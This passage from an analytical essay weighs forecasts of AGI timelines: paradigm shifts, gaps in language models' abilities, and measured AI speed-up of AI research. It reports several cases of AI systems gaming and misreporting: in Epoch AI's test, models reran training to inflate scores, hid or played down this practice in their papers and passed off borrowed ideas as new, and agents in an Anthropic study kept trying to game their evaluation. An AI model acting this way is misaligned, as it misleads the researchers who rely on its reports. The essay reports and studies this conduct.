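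To estimate how long that takes, Alexander uses Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that something will last about as long again as it has lasted already. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the median wait for a step of the same size is another nine years. The rule comes from assuming that the present is a random moment in the interval between two such steps. If *a* years have passed since the last one, then:

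chance of the next step within *t* years = t ÷ (a + t)

The chance reaches 25% when *t* is a third of *a*. That gives Alexander's figures of three years for a step like the transformer and about five for one like deep learning. The formula also gives the rest of the distribution:

| Size of the missing step | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The transformer (2017) | 36% | 53% | 69% |
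| Modern deep learning (2010) | 24% | 38% | 56% |
| Multi-layer networks (1967) | 8% | 14% | 25% |

A sceptic who is 80% sure that AGI needs a step like the transformer should therefore put the chance of waiting more than ten years for it at about 38% (0.8 × 0.47). If the step has to be like deep learning, the chance is about 49%. Neither figure supports much confidence that AGI is far off. But Alexander does not mention that the rule that gives a 25% chance of another step like the transformer within three years also gives a 25% chance of none for 27 years.

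His sequence is a biased sample because he built it backwards from today's chatbots. It includes the steps that led to them but none of the research programmes that led nowhere, such as the hand-written rules that dominated AI in the 1970s. The recent entries are also smaller advances. Training on human feedback, for example, was a much smaller step than the invention of neural networks. Alexander avoids some of these problems by timing only from the transformer and from deep learning, but each estimate then rests on a single event.

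The rule can be badly wrong, as it would have been between 1967 and 2010. A forecaster using it in 1968, one year after multi-layer networks, would have given a 2% chance to a wait as long as the one that followed. A forecaster using it in 2009 would have expected to wait another 42 years, and would have given a 2% chance to a breakthrough within a year, which is what happened. The rule makes errors like these near the start and end of any long gap. They are a reason to use it to estimate the range of uncertainty, which is very wide, and not the median.

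The forecast also depends on how many steps are missing. Suppose steps the size of the transformer arrive at random, one every nine years on average. The chance of at least one within ten years is 67%, but the chance of at least two is 30%. Alexander's argument assumes that one is enough. Ruthenis also thinks that few insights remain, and in March 2025 he put them 5 to 15 years away, between 2030 and 2040. Byrnes guesses 5 to 25 years. Sceptics who give dates thus overlap with forecasters who extrapolate from language models, such as Eli Lifland, whose median for AI that matches top experts was early 2035 at the start of 2026.

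Alexander expects only a short delay after the discovery. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but he argues that developers spent most of that time scaling up, and the chips needed for that now exist. Ruthenis also expects the remaining work to be quick, taking under a year, and Byrnes expects it to take very few person-years. Respondents to *Foom & Doom 1* expect any new kind of AI to spend a fair amount of time passing through the range of human ability.

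### Whether companies would switch in time

Alexander also argues that companies need no new paradigm as long as more computing power still improves language models' results. If that stops, he expects a few months of confusion while the leading laboratories try the proposals they already have, and then progress at the old rate. Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind takes a similar view. In his essay on the step from AGI to superintelligence, summarised in *Что будет после AGI* (2026), he treats new paradigms as one of four routes, alongside scaling, large groups of cooperating agents, and AI that improves itself. According to HeadTopics' *ジェネワイン氏が警鐘*, he expects competition to shift effort to the other routes if one stalls.

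The weak point is the assumption that companies would notice. In June 2026 Byrnes wrote that he regretted using the word "plateau" for what he expects of language models. He pointed out that chess programs have never reached a plateau, and each version easily beats the one before, but they are not going to take over the world. Language models might likewise keep getting better at some things and stay bad at others that matter. Scores and revenue would then keep rising, and nobody would have an obvious reason to redirect thousands of researchers, so the months of confusion might start very late.

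Some of the search is already under way, however. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites The Economist's count of 29 research laboratories founded over two years, which have raised $23 billion between them. Not all of them are looking for an alternative to language models, but SSI probably is. Nvidia put $5 billion into SSI in July 2026 and promised it access to Nvidia's newest chips, according to Xataka's *Mientras miramos hacia OpenAI y Anthropic, la auténtica revolución de la IA*. Google DeepMind announced work on world models at the start of 2025. A small laboratory that made a discovery would still have to persuade a company with enough chips to take it up, but the scale of investment suggests that investors are funding alternatives without waiting for scaling to fail.

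Alexander is right that the number of AI researchers has grown very fast, and he thinks this offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In the search for a new paradigm, that is true only to the extent that the new researchers work on it. Most of them work on language models, so until the field switches to a new paradigm, the growth mostly speeds up language model research.

### Whether language models would find it themselves

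If language models can invent their successor, we can't assume the search for it will be slow, whatever Lindy's Law implies. Byrnes thinks they can't. He expects them always to be worse than people at the kind of research that produces a new paradigm, and to help only as tools, so people would make most of the discoveries at about the historical pace. One reason, from his thought experiment, is that a new paradigm is a set of interlocking concepts that doesn't appear in any training data.

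A commenter on *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* questions whether automated AI research needs deep new concepts. Statistics, machine learning and the engineering of fast programs already have well-developed concepts, and many easy improvements need hardly any new ones. If so, language models could automate most of the work on language models, and the resulting systems might be good enough to find what is missing.

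Sceptics can accept the first half of that and reject the second. When a company improves an existing kind of model, it can measure its progress by a falling error or a rising benchmark score. A new kind of AI usually starts out worse than the mature one it will replace, so for a while the same measures make it look like a mistake. An AI researcher trained on checkable success would be weakest at developing a new kind of AI. People are not very good at this either, but a few are willing to persist for twenty years, as the early advocates of neural networks did.

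There is also a position between the two. AI research includes routine coding, designing large systems, and coming up with new ideas and choosing which to pursue. An AI that did only the coding would leave the rest to a small number of senior people and their big experiments. One sceptical estimate is that such an AI could double their output but not multiply it by ten. Those who expect a larger gain reply that engineering is most of the labour, and that fast execution matters about as much as research taste.

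Whether AGI needs a new paradigm affects how much human effort remains as well as when AGI arrives. The table uses an invented case in which 500 people would need six years to find the new paradigm unaided. It applies the earlier sections' square-root penalty for parallel work and ignores any shortage of chips.

| Who searches | Years | Human person-years |
|---|---|---|
| 500 people without AI | 6 | 3,000 |
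| 500 people whose output AI doubles | 3 | 1,500 |
| 5,000 people without AI, after companies switch | 1.9 | 9,500 |
| 5,000 people whose output AI doubles | 0.9 | 4,700 |
| AI researchers directed by 50 people | Depends on experiments | 50 a year |

When companies switch, the search takes less time but more human work, because so many people duplicate one another's efforts. Byrnes's answer corresponds to the first four rows. If the opposite answer is right, most of the remaining human effort goes into automating AI research, and the automated researchers have to find the new paradigm as well. A shortage of chips could slow them down, since a method that works only at scale would need large experiments whether people or AIs thought of it.

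LeCun's position is closer to the middle of this debate than his talk of a dead end suggests, because he says language models excel at code and mathematics. If he is right, they can write much of the software for world models and work through much of the theory. The people at AMI Labs would still have to decide what to build, and to test it on video and robots that run in real time.

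## The abilities language models are said to lack

Sceptics who expect language models to fall short of AGI usually name something the models cannot do. Several have published lists of unsolved problems, which repeatedly include learning on the job, learning from few examples, coping with unfamiliar problems, planning, and staying reliable. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), Tsvi and Abram, two researchers who worry about the dangers of AI, argued over a harder problem, the ability to come up with ideas. Abram put the chance of AI that rapidly improves itself without limit by 2029 at about 50%. Tsvi thought nobody had made a good argument for that much confidence.

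Abram relied heavily on the fact that companies had already raised the limit on what models can do twice. A model that only predicts human text can at best do what the people who wrote the text could do. Training on human feedback raised the limit to what people can recognise as good. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks raised it again, because a program can mark an answer that no person could have written.

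Someone who attended a live debate between the two compared this to whack-a-mole. A critic names a shortcoming, an optimist proposes a fix, and after enough rounds both should expect shortcomings that nobody has named yet. Abram replied that companies can retry a failed fix as often as they like. He added that the models need only the abilities that speed up AI research, since better models could then work on the rest. If he is right, those abilities matter much more for a forecast than the others on the lists.

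### Learning on the job

A released model's weights stay fixed, so whatever it picks up during a job has to fit in its context window or its notes. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes writing an essay with a model and rewriting its bad suggestions for roughly the first four paragraphs. After that, its suggestions match what he wants and become useful, but the improvement is lost when the session ends. He doubts that written summaries can preserve such knowledge in fields other than software, and compares relying on them to teaching someone the saxophone through a long text.

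Tsvi's claim is broader. He thinks a company could keep training a model on its daily experience and still not get a system that learns as people do. The model would mostly gain what was in the new data, and would not quickly form analogies or rework its concepts. If Tsvi is right, the field needs a better way of learning, whereas Patel's argument implies only that it needs a better memory.

Engineering has already improved models' memory. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC, a puzzle benchmark that requires long series of actions, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when testers changed the software around it. The official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and eventually dropped the oldest actions too. The testers kept the reasoning and summarized the old actions, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.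 A later model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% on an interactive reasoning benchmark and nearly 100% with a custom adapter, according to R&D World.

Agents also improve during a long task. In about 38,000 hours of work on 134 real-world tasks, each lasting at least twelve hours, their performance rose along a smooth S-shaped curve, and the speed of learning roughly doubled every three months from one model generation to the next. But these tasks gave the agents rich feedback throughout. Epoch AI's researchers found much less learning when they had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro play a complex board game and keep notes on what they had learned. After 30 attempts the models were no better, as Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*

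Changing the weights is the more direct remedy. Huxiu's *RSI技术版图更新* (2026) describes a method called Self-Rewriting, in which a model with 27 billion weights edited its own weights. It gained 6.6 percentage points on maths problems it had not seen and improved for eight rounds in a row. It also repaired a damaged copy of itself, raising the copy's score on an image benchmark from 7% to 70%. Smaller models gained nothing or got worse. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Dawn of a New AI Paradigm* takes an MIT study on editing weights directly as a sign that AI research will eventually need no human in the loop. That is a lot to conclude from such early work. Huxiu's model improved on problems with known answers, but a new employee spends most of the first month finding out which answers people want.

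### Learning from few examples

A language model trains on 20 trillion fragments of text, vastly more than any child needs to learn to talk. Tsvi counts this as evidence that the models lack whatever lets people learn so quickly, though he considers it a side issue. He said he would find it very strange if somebody reached GPT-4's level by training on ten times as many books as a well-read person reads in fifty years, and that it would shorten his timelines somewhat. At a book a week and 100,000 words a book, that training set would be 2.6 billion words, about one six-thousandth of the usual amount.

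Abram used to think language models needed so much data because transformers had to memorise many cases where a person could use one generalisation. He changed his mind because of the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train models on roughly as much language as a person learns from. With some changes to the network and repeated passes over the same text, transformers reached the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019. GPT-2 is far weaker than GPT-4, but the teams had small budgets. Companies have had little reason to try this at scale while new text was plentiful, but Abram expects them to do so when it runs short.

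For forecasting, the data needed to build a model matters less than the number of examples the finished model needs for an unfamiliar task, because a company pays for the training data only once per model. The 2026 evidence on how many examples models need is mixed. In announcements that Zvi quotes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 controls physical robots much better than earlier Claude models, even on tasks it never explicitly trained on. On RoboDojo, which tests control of a simulated two-armed robot from camera images, it beat the other frontier models and most systems built specifically for robots.

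The model was "never explicitly trained on" these physical tasks, though its training data presumably contained a good deal about robots, bottle caps and puzzle cubes. The result should still surprise a sceptic who expected language models to need thousands of demonstrations for each new physical task. In the board game, by contrast, the models did not improve over thirty attempts, though that should have been plenty for a person to get better.

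### Forming new concepts

Tsvi distinguishes having an idea "originarily", which means being its source, from copying it. A child works out for herself what a chair is and only afterwards attaches the word to it, so she has the concept originarily even though billions of people already have it. He thinks language models get their concepts from people instead, and that AGI depends above all on the ability to have ideas originarily. He argues that evolution found the algorithms behind this ability through an enormously rich search, and that researchers have found only a few of them.

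Abram conceded much of the evidence. He found no mistakes when he used a language model like a textbook on category theory, but it made basic ones when he asked it to apply the theory in a slightly unusual way. When he asked for a proof of a new theorem, it usually produced a plausible argument that somewhere assumed the conclusion. Newer models made the same mistake, but it was harder to spot. He guessed that this happens because training rewards a satisfying answer over an admission of failure.

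He nevertheless thought that models could get very far without Tsvi's kind of originality. They could combine existing knowledge step by step until they had everything that follows from it, which he called its deductive closure. They might also infer general rules from particular cases. In one experiment, a model trained only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function could sometimes write the function's code.

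Mathematical results from late 2026 strongly suggest that he was right about deduction. In October OpenAI published solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems and to many others, using an average of about three hours of its "Pro" computing per question, according to Zvi in *AI #189*. In November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. The start-up Physical Superintelligence, using an unreleased Anthropic model, proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on the third day of a run. The conjecture is, roughly, that on most random inputs a quantum computer cannot answer a yes-or-no question with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. Scott Aaronson, one of the two researchers it is named after, has announced that it has been proved, and other experts have worked through the argument.

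Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, has accepted the proofs of both the Riemann hypothesis and the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. It would have rejected circular arguments like those Abram kept finding in 2025. These results also refute the idea that models can only solve problems similar to ones whose solutions they have read.

Whether the models formed new concepts is a separate question, because a proof can be new even if every concept in it is old. Such a proof belongs to Abram's deductive closure. The Riemann proof at first took 17.4 million lines of Lean, and Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000, according to Zvi in *AI #196*. The first version was more than 200 times as long, which suggests that the search kept many correct but unneeded steps. Finding the short version suggests a better grasp of what the argument requires. Neither settles the question,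 so mathematicians will have to read the proofs and see whether they contain an idea that other people start using on other problems, which could take years.

The volume of search also matters. Many people attribute OpenAI's solution of the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, to a large swarm of agents. Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, based on experiments with groups of agents, that extra copies mostly speed up the work, while their contribution to solving harder problems shrinks quickly and may stop altogether. If so, the mathematics results depended more on the underlying models than on the number of copies. A swarm whose attempts almost all fail is useful only if the successful one is easy to identify, and few fields have an automatic checker like Lean.

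### Long and ill-defined work

Ilya Sutskever said in 2023 that if language models turned out to be an economic disappointment, the most likely reason would be poor reliability. Small error rates compound over long jobs. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a hundred dependent steps without error in 37% of attempts (0.99^100). At 99.9%, it does so in 90%. People are not 99.9% reliable either, but they notice most of their mistakes and go back to fix them, so the ability to recover can matter more than the error rate.

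The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on whole freelance projects, including architectural drawings, video, data analysis and web applications. AI systems completed 2.5% of the projects when the index began in October 2025. In July 2026 Claude Fable 5 completed 16.1%, against 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5, according to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*. The success rate rose more than sixfold in nine months, but the best system still failed about five projects in six.

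Research often comes without the instructions that a client gives for a freelance project, and Kirgis and colleagues designed a test of such work. They took the central question from each of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet published, so the answers could not have leaked into the agent's training. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables of figures have drifted from its training data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 of model use, rented chips and access to the web. The researchers who had written the original paper then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

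The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and assembled two complete papers. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction beforehand had expected the agents to hit errors they could not recover from. The human authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

Both agents began with sensible hypotheses, similar to the human authors', but dropped them too soon. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other tried six approaches in fourteen hours, abandoned each after small tests, and spent the remaining 110 hours on a paper arguing that such a detector was impossible. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, who graded the paper, called the inference a "'proof by example' fallacy".

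The agents could consult an AI reviewer, which never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the objections that the human graders later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They never started over, although they could have handed the question to a fresh copy with no memory of the failed attempts. They also lost track of instructions as the days passed. Both papers exceeded the page limit, and both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

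Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, in case the first software had caused the poor results. The new agent improved on the first by finding a realistic dataset, but its experiments were also too small and it also contributed nothing new. It spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days, with nearly a hundred hours left.

Two papers are a small sample, the graders knew that an AI had written them, and some of the project's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. The agents also had to submit something, which may have pushed one of them towards a negative result. These are reasons to be careful about estimating how often agents would fail, but they do little to explain failures this clear, and the same behaviour appears in the logs of every run.

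Some of the faults look easy to fix. Losing track of instructions or the budget is a problem of memory and software, and companies can train agents to avoid it. Dropping a good idea after a weak test is harder to correct, because the agent would have to recognise that the test was weak.

### Research judgement

Research taste matters most to the forecasts because the models of AI progress multiply everything else by it. Sceptics claim that language models can carry out research but cannot direct it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises Epoch AI's test of the whole research process, from having an idea to showing that it works.

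Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each and asked them to invent a new method for training a model after pretraining. It compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique recently published by human researchers in which a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access. Both started from a strong existing method, and the test measured how much of SDPO's improvement over that method they could match.

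Sol reached 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. But its method slowed training, and at equal training time the part that counted under the rules reached 15%. That part also seems to have come from earlier methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both papers made the work look better than it was. The two models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Their transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate the results, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its paper mentioned the practice only in passing, and Sol's left it out. Both papers also presented borrowed ideas as new. A company that relied on such an agent would have to check everything it reported, which would use up much of the labour it had hoped to save.

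Two newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory without mentioning it. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it, gave up after several bad results and produced something else. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the paper itself, but no model matched the original even with that help, so a shortage of new ideas cannot be the whole explanation.

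SDPO is a demanding standard because it is a human idea that worked, and most ideas that people try for a few weeks do not. The test has one target so far, and Epoch AI plans to expand it. Epoch AI also notes that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

Language models do better at research when a program can score the results. Anthropic had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 work on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of using a weak model to train a stronger one without holding it back. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning known methods and reached 0.23. The copies of Claude reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000.

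The method generalized poorly. It reached 0.94 when tested on maths but 0.47 on computer code, and it made no significant difference to Claude Sonnet 4, a model that Anthropic sold, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*. The agents also kept trying to game the evaluation. A follow-up in August 2026, reported in The Indian Express' *AI models are getting better at training other models, Anthropic study finds*, used Claude Opus 4.8 to correct specific kinds of bad behaviour in models. It improved scores on all ten benchmarks without making the models worse overall, and its best method beat experienced researchers' proposals within about six hours on average. But the agents' work can only be as good as the benchmarks, which people still have to write.

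P-Zero Research's evaluation tests research taste separately from the rest of the work. Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research tasks with checkable answers, which made Brendan Halstead think automated coding might come sooner. Zvi's summary of the evidence as of October 2026 is that "AIs are good at the type of research taste we can measure". The words "we can measure" are an important qualification. The researcher Andrej Karpathy spent months tuning a small model by hand, then let an agent work on it for one night, and the agent found adjustments he had missed. He expects much less progress on work without a clear score, according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*.

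Language models can do poorly on research tasks even when progress is measurable. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) tested 13 models on 45 tasks supplied by about 60 AI researchers. Each task had a working starting point and a best possible score. The strongest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, closed an average of 29.7% of the gap between the two, and no model averaged more than 6.2% on the pretraining tasks. Human researchers might not reach the best possible scores either, so these percentages reveal little about how the models compare with people. The weak pretraining results are more informative, because pretraining experiments cost the most and an agent can try the fewest things. Prime Intellect ran agents without internet access on a measurable training problem and found large differences between models in which experiments they chose and how well they interpreted noisy results. None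 of its runs produced a fundamentally new method.

At OpenAI, language models seem to be starting to contribute research ideas. Researchers who worked on pretraining GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, credited people with every idea they considered central. Two months later, for GPT-6.2 Astra, some of them described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited it with key insights, and another said his own idea worked properly only after Codex suggested a change, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Researchers in later training and safety monitoring still named only human ideas for both models, and some colleagues said the agents lack taste. These are a few people's recollections, but they concern the development of real frontier models, which no outside test covers.

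Reinforcement learning might teach models judgement if companies could grade it. The AI reviews in the Kirgis experiment found many of the faults that experts found, which suggests that a reliable AI reviewer could do the grading in training. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate. Companies could test whether a reviewer is reliable by giving it good and bad papers written after its training and comparing its verdicts with what the field later thought of them.

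### Telling the gaps apart

If engineers can remove a weakness by changing only the software around a model, the model did not lack the ability. GPT-5.6 Sol's ARC score nearly tripled after such a change. Kirgis and colleagues tried to fix poor judgement the same way, without success. They revised their software after the pilot runs, asked Claude Fable 5 to improve it further, and switched to different software. More reasoning per step improved the writing and the literature review but left the main faults in place. Better software therefore seems unlikely to fix poor judgement in models of mid-2026, and any engineering fix would have to come through training.

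If more of the same training gives models judgement, agents' scores on open-ended research should rise from one model generation to the next without a new kind of network, as their scores on freelance projects have. Kirgis and colleagues' method, shadow evaluation, can test this because new unpublished papers appear all the time. They plan to repeat their evaluations with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. If two or three generations of models do more and more engineering but still get scores of 1 and 2, that would be good evidence of a gap that current methods do not close.

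Researchers could also test how much agents depend on automatic scoring by having an agent work on the same research problem twice, once with a program that marks each attempt and once with only a description of a good answer. If newer models do better in both cases, the skills they learn from checkable tasks are carrying over to the rest of research. If they improve only when the program marks their attempts, the mathematics results of 2026 are much weaker evidence about AI research than they seem, and forecasters should predict slower progress in research taste but leave their estimates for coding unchanged.

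Tsvi says his timelines would shorten a lot if a model created interesting new concepts, or at least reinvented old ones that it could not have copied. His example is Cantor's diagonal argument, the nineteenth-century proof that some infinities are larger than others. To test this, researchers would have to train a model on text from which they had removed the argument and everything derived from it, then see whether the model could work it out from scratch. Steven Byrnes proposed a similar experiment with linear algebra, except that he would give the model the textbooks afterwards.

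## How much AI is already speeding up AI research

Models with these gaps can still make researchers faster, so the remaining work can take less time. If AI made every researcher twice as productive, for example, a laboratory of 1,000 would finish 5,000 person-years of research in two and a half years instead of five. A forecaster who estimated the remaining work correctly could still be wrong about the date by years if they misjudged how much AI helps.

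AI's help can be measured as uplift, which is how much more productive a worker becomes, or as acceleration, which is how much faster AI capabilities improve overall. Suppose a team's experiments each take ten days, four for writing code and six for waiting on a training run. If AI makes the coding four times as fast, the coding uplift is 4, but each experiment still takes seven days, so the team runs experiments only 1.4 times as fast. If a third of the company's progress comes from larger training runs, as Greenblatt estimates, and AI doesn't speed up that part, the acceleration is about 1.3. Dividing the remaining years by 4 instead of 1.3 would make the forecast time to AGI about three times too short.

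### Trials with software developers

Controlled trials are the most direct way to measure how much AI speeds up work. In METR's first trial, from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers listed tasks on their own projects, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers' estimates of AI's effect on their working time were too favorable by about 40 percentage points. The trial tested the tools of early 2025, and METR thinks developers have benefited more from AI since then.

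A second trial began in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. METR (2026) reported in February that the ten returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the 47 new ones 4% less. These results correspond to uplifts of 1.22 and 1.04, and the second is Kokotajlo's lower bound. Both confidence intervals extended to 9% more time with AI, so the results are consistent with AI making no difference.

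METR considers the trial unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for that reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but two hours with AI. Other developers declined to take part, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

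A trial can miss most of the speedup from AI if developers leave out the tasks it helps with most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of ten hours each, and AI saves 5% of the time on eight of them and 90% on the other two. AI reduces the total from 100 hours to 78, an uplift of 1.28. If the developer leaves out the two tasks with the 90% saving, the trial measures an uplift of only 1.05. METR expects the real bias to be limited, since only a minority of developers and tasks are missing. But the missing developers include the keenest users of AI, who are probably the most similar to staff at an AI company.

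### Surveys and records of finished work

Surveys don't require anyone to work without AI, but they only collect people's impressions. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, academics and company founders, about how much faster AI made them and how much more valuable it made their work. The median answer was 3 times for speed but only 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on the wording. The answers differ because people use AI for things they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might use AI to quickly build an interactive dashboard that would have taken far longer by hand but doesn't help the project much.

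Respondents put the value multiplier at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and predicted 2.5 for March 2027. The gain above 1 therefore doubled about every seven months over the first year, while Kokotajlo assumes a doubling time of five months for coding at AI companies. Respondents expected the next doubling to take about 20 months.

METR doubts that the gains are as large as people reported. Its own employees gave lower estimates of value than any other group, perhaps because they knew how far the developers in the first trial had misjudged their own gains. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

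Records of finished work don't depend on memory. Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to the public code of OpenAI's Codex. For each change the project accepted, three language models estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. Epoch AI took the middle estimate and totaled each person's hours for each day.

| Quarter | Person-days studied | Days with 12 or more hours' work | Days with 24 or more hours' work |
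|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 (from mid-April) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 (to mid-June) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

Nobody could do 24 hours of work by hand in a day, so the last column counts days that were impossible without AI. The 2% in the first row is two days out of 101, and the share doesn't clearly rise until 2026. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper bound on the time AI saved, because engineers without AI would have written less code or different code. The three models ranked the changes in almost the same order, but for the median change the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest.

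Anthropic has published its employees' own estimates. Its surveys for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents, and the fourfold gain with Mythos Preview came from a poll of 130 people on the company's Slack. The LessWrong user wunan suspected that an earlier system card's figures for heavy users, a median of 2 and a mean above 3, were inflated. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and judged that its survey provided little evidence about risk, because of the survey's size and framing and because people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

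In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per person per day as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) nevertheless argued that it implied a large gain for researchers. Kwa calculated that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, every standard economic model gives a researcher uplift above 2 from coding agents alone.

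Under the Cobb-Douglas formula, eight times the code doubles research output if coding has a weight of one third and other work stays the same (8^(1/3) = 2). If research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, researchers could only have used eight times the code if they did eight times as much research. The weak point is the assumption about code quality, because AI often writes longer code than a person would. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

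By October, Anthropic employees said in informal Slack polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR guesses that people answering Anthropic's surveys estimate how long their present tasks would take without AI. They do many of those tasks only because AI made them quick, so their answers would be too high.

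### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR then tried to measure acceleration itself. Its staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

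According to Zvi, the data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, and what the company spent on running its own agents. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

The main published measurement uses Anthropic's benchmark index, AECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. After considering other evidence as well, most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

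Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. A large speed-up would be surprising because research has diminishing returns and depends on growing computing power, so doubling the pace probably takes a remarkable increase in some other input (METR, reprinted in German in uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*).

### Whether the pace doubled

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the estimate also depends on an assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed. Other reasonable assumptions give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit the data about equally well. The estimate is 1.4 when the analysis includes models from all developers. METR says this estimate may be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were too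 low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

This range is wide for a forecaster. If the pace then stays constant, six years of work at the old pace would take 3.2 years at 1.9 times that pace, 4.3 years at 1.4 times and 5.5 years at 1.1 times.

Another doubt is whether the trend became steeper or jumped once. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, scored far above Anthropic's other models. The results from public models alone could reflect a single jump at Mythos, with no other change in the rate of progress. METR also used results from three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October. They continued the steeper trend, which made a lasting change more plausible than a single jump. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), these models are also why METR's figure is higher than the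 1.7 that Anthropic published with Claude Haiku 5.5.

The two explanations can be combined. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos and a new slope after it, and found that a slope 1.63 times the old one fits quite well. If the new slope starts ten weeks later, to give Anthropic time to benefit from using the model, it is 1.69 times the old one. dprkay guesses that Anthropic progressed about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and reached double speed only recently. A jump would therefore lower the estimated pace for the past year but barely change the estimate of the present pace, which matters more for a forecast.

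METR says Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. If a normal pace had been 25% higher than the one METR used for comparison, the acceleration would be about 1.5. METR has no full answer to this, and lists it among the reasons its estimate may be too high, along with AECI's concentration on tasks that are easy to check and factors other than AI. The estimate may also be too low, because some growth rates seem to have increased further in recent months and AECI has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

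### What caused it

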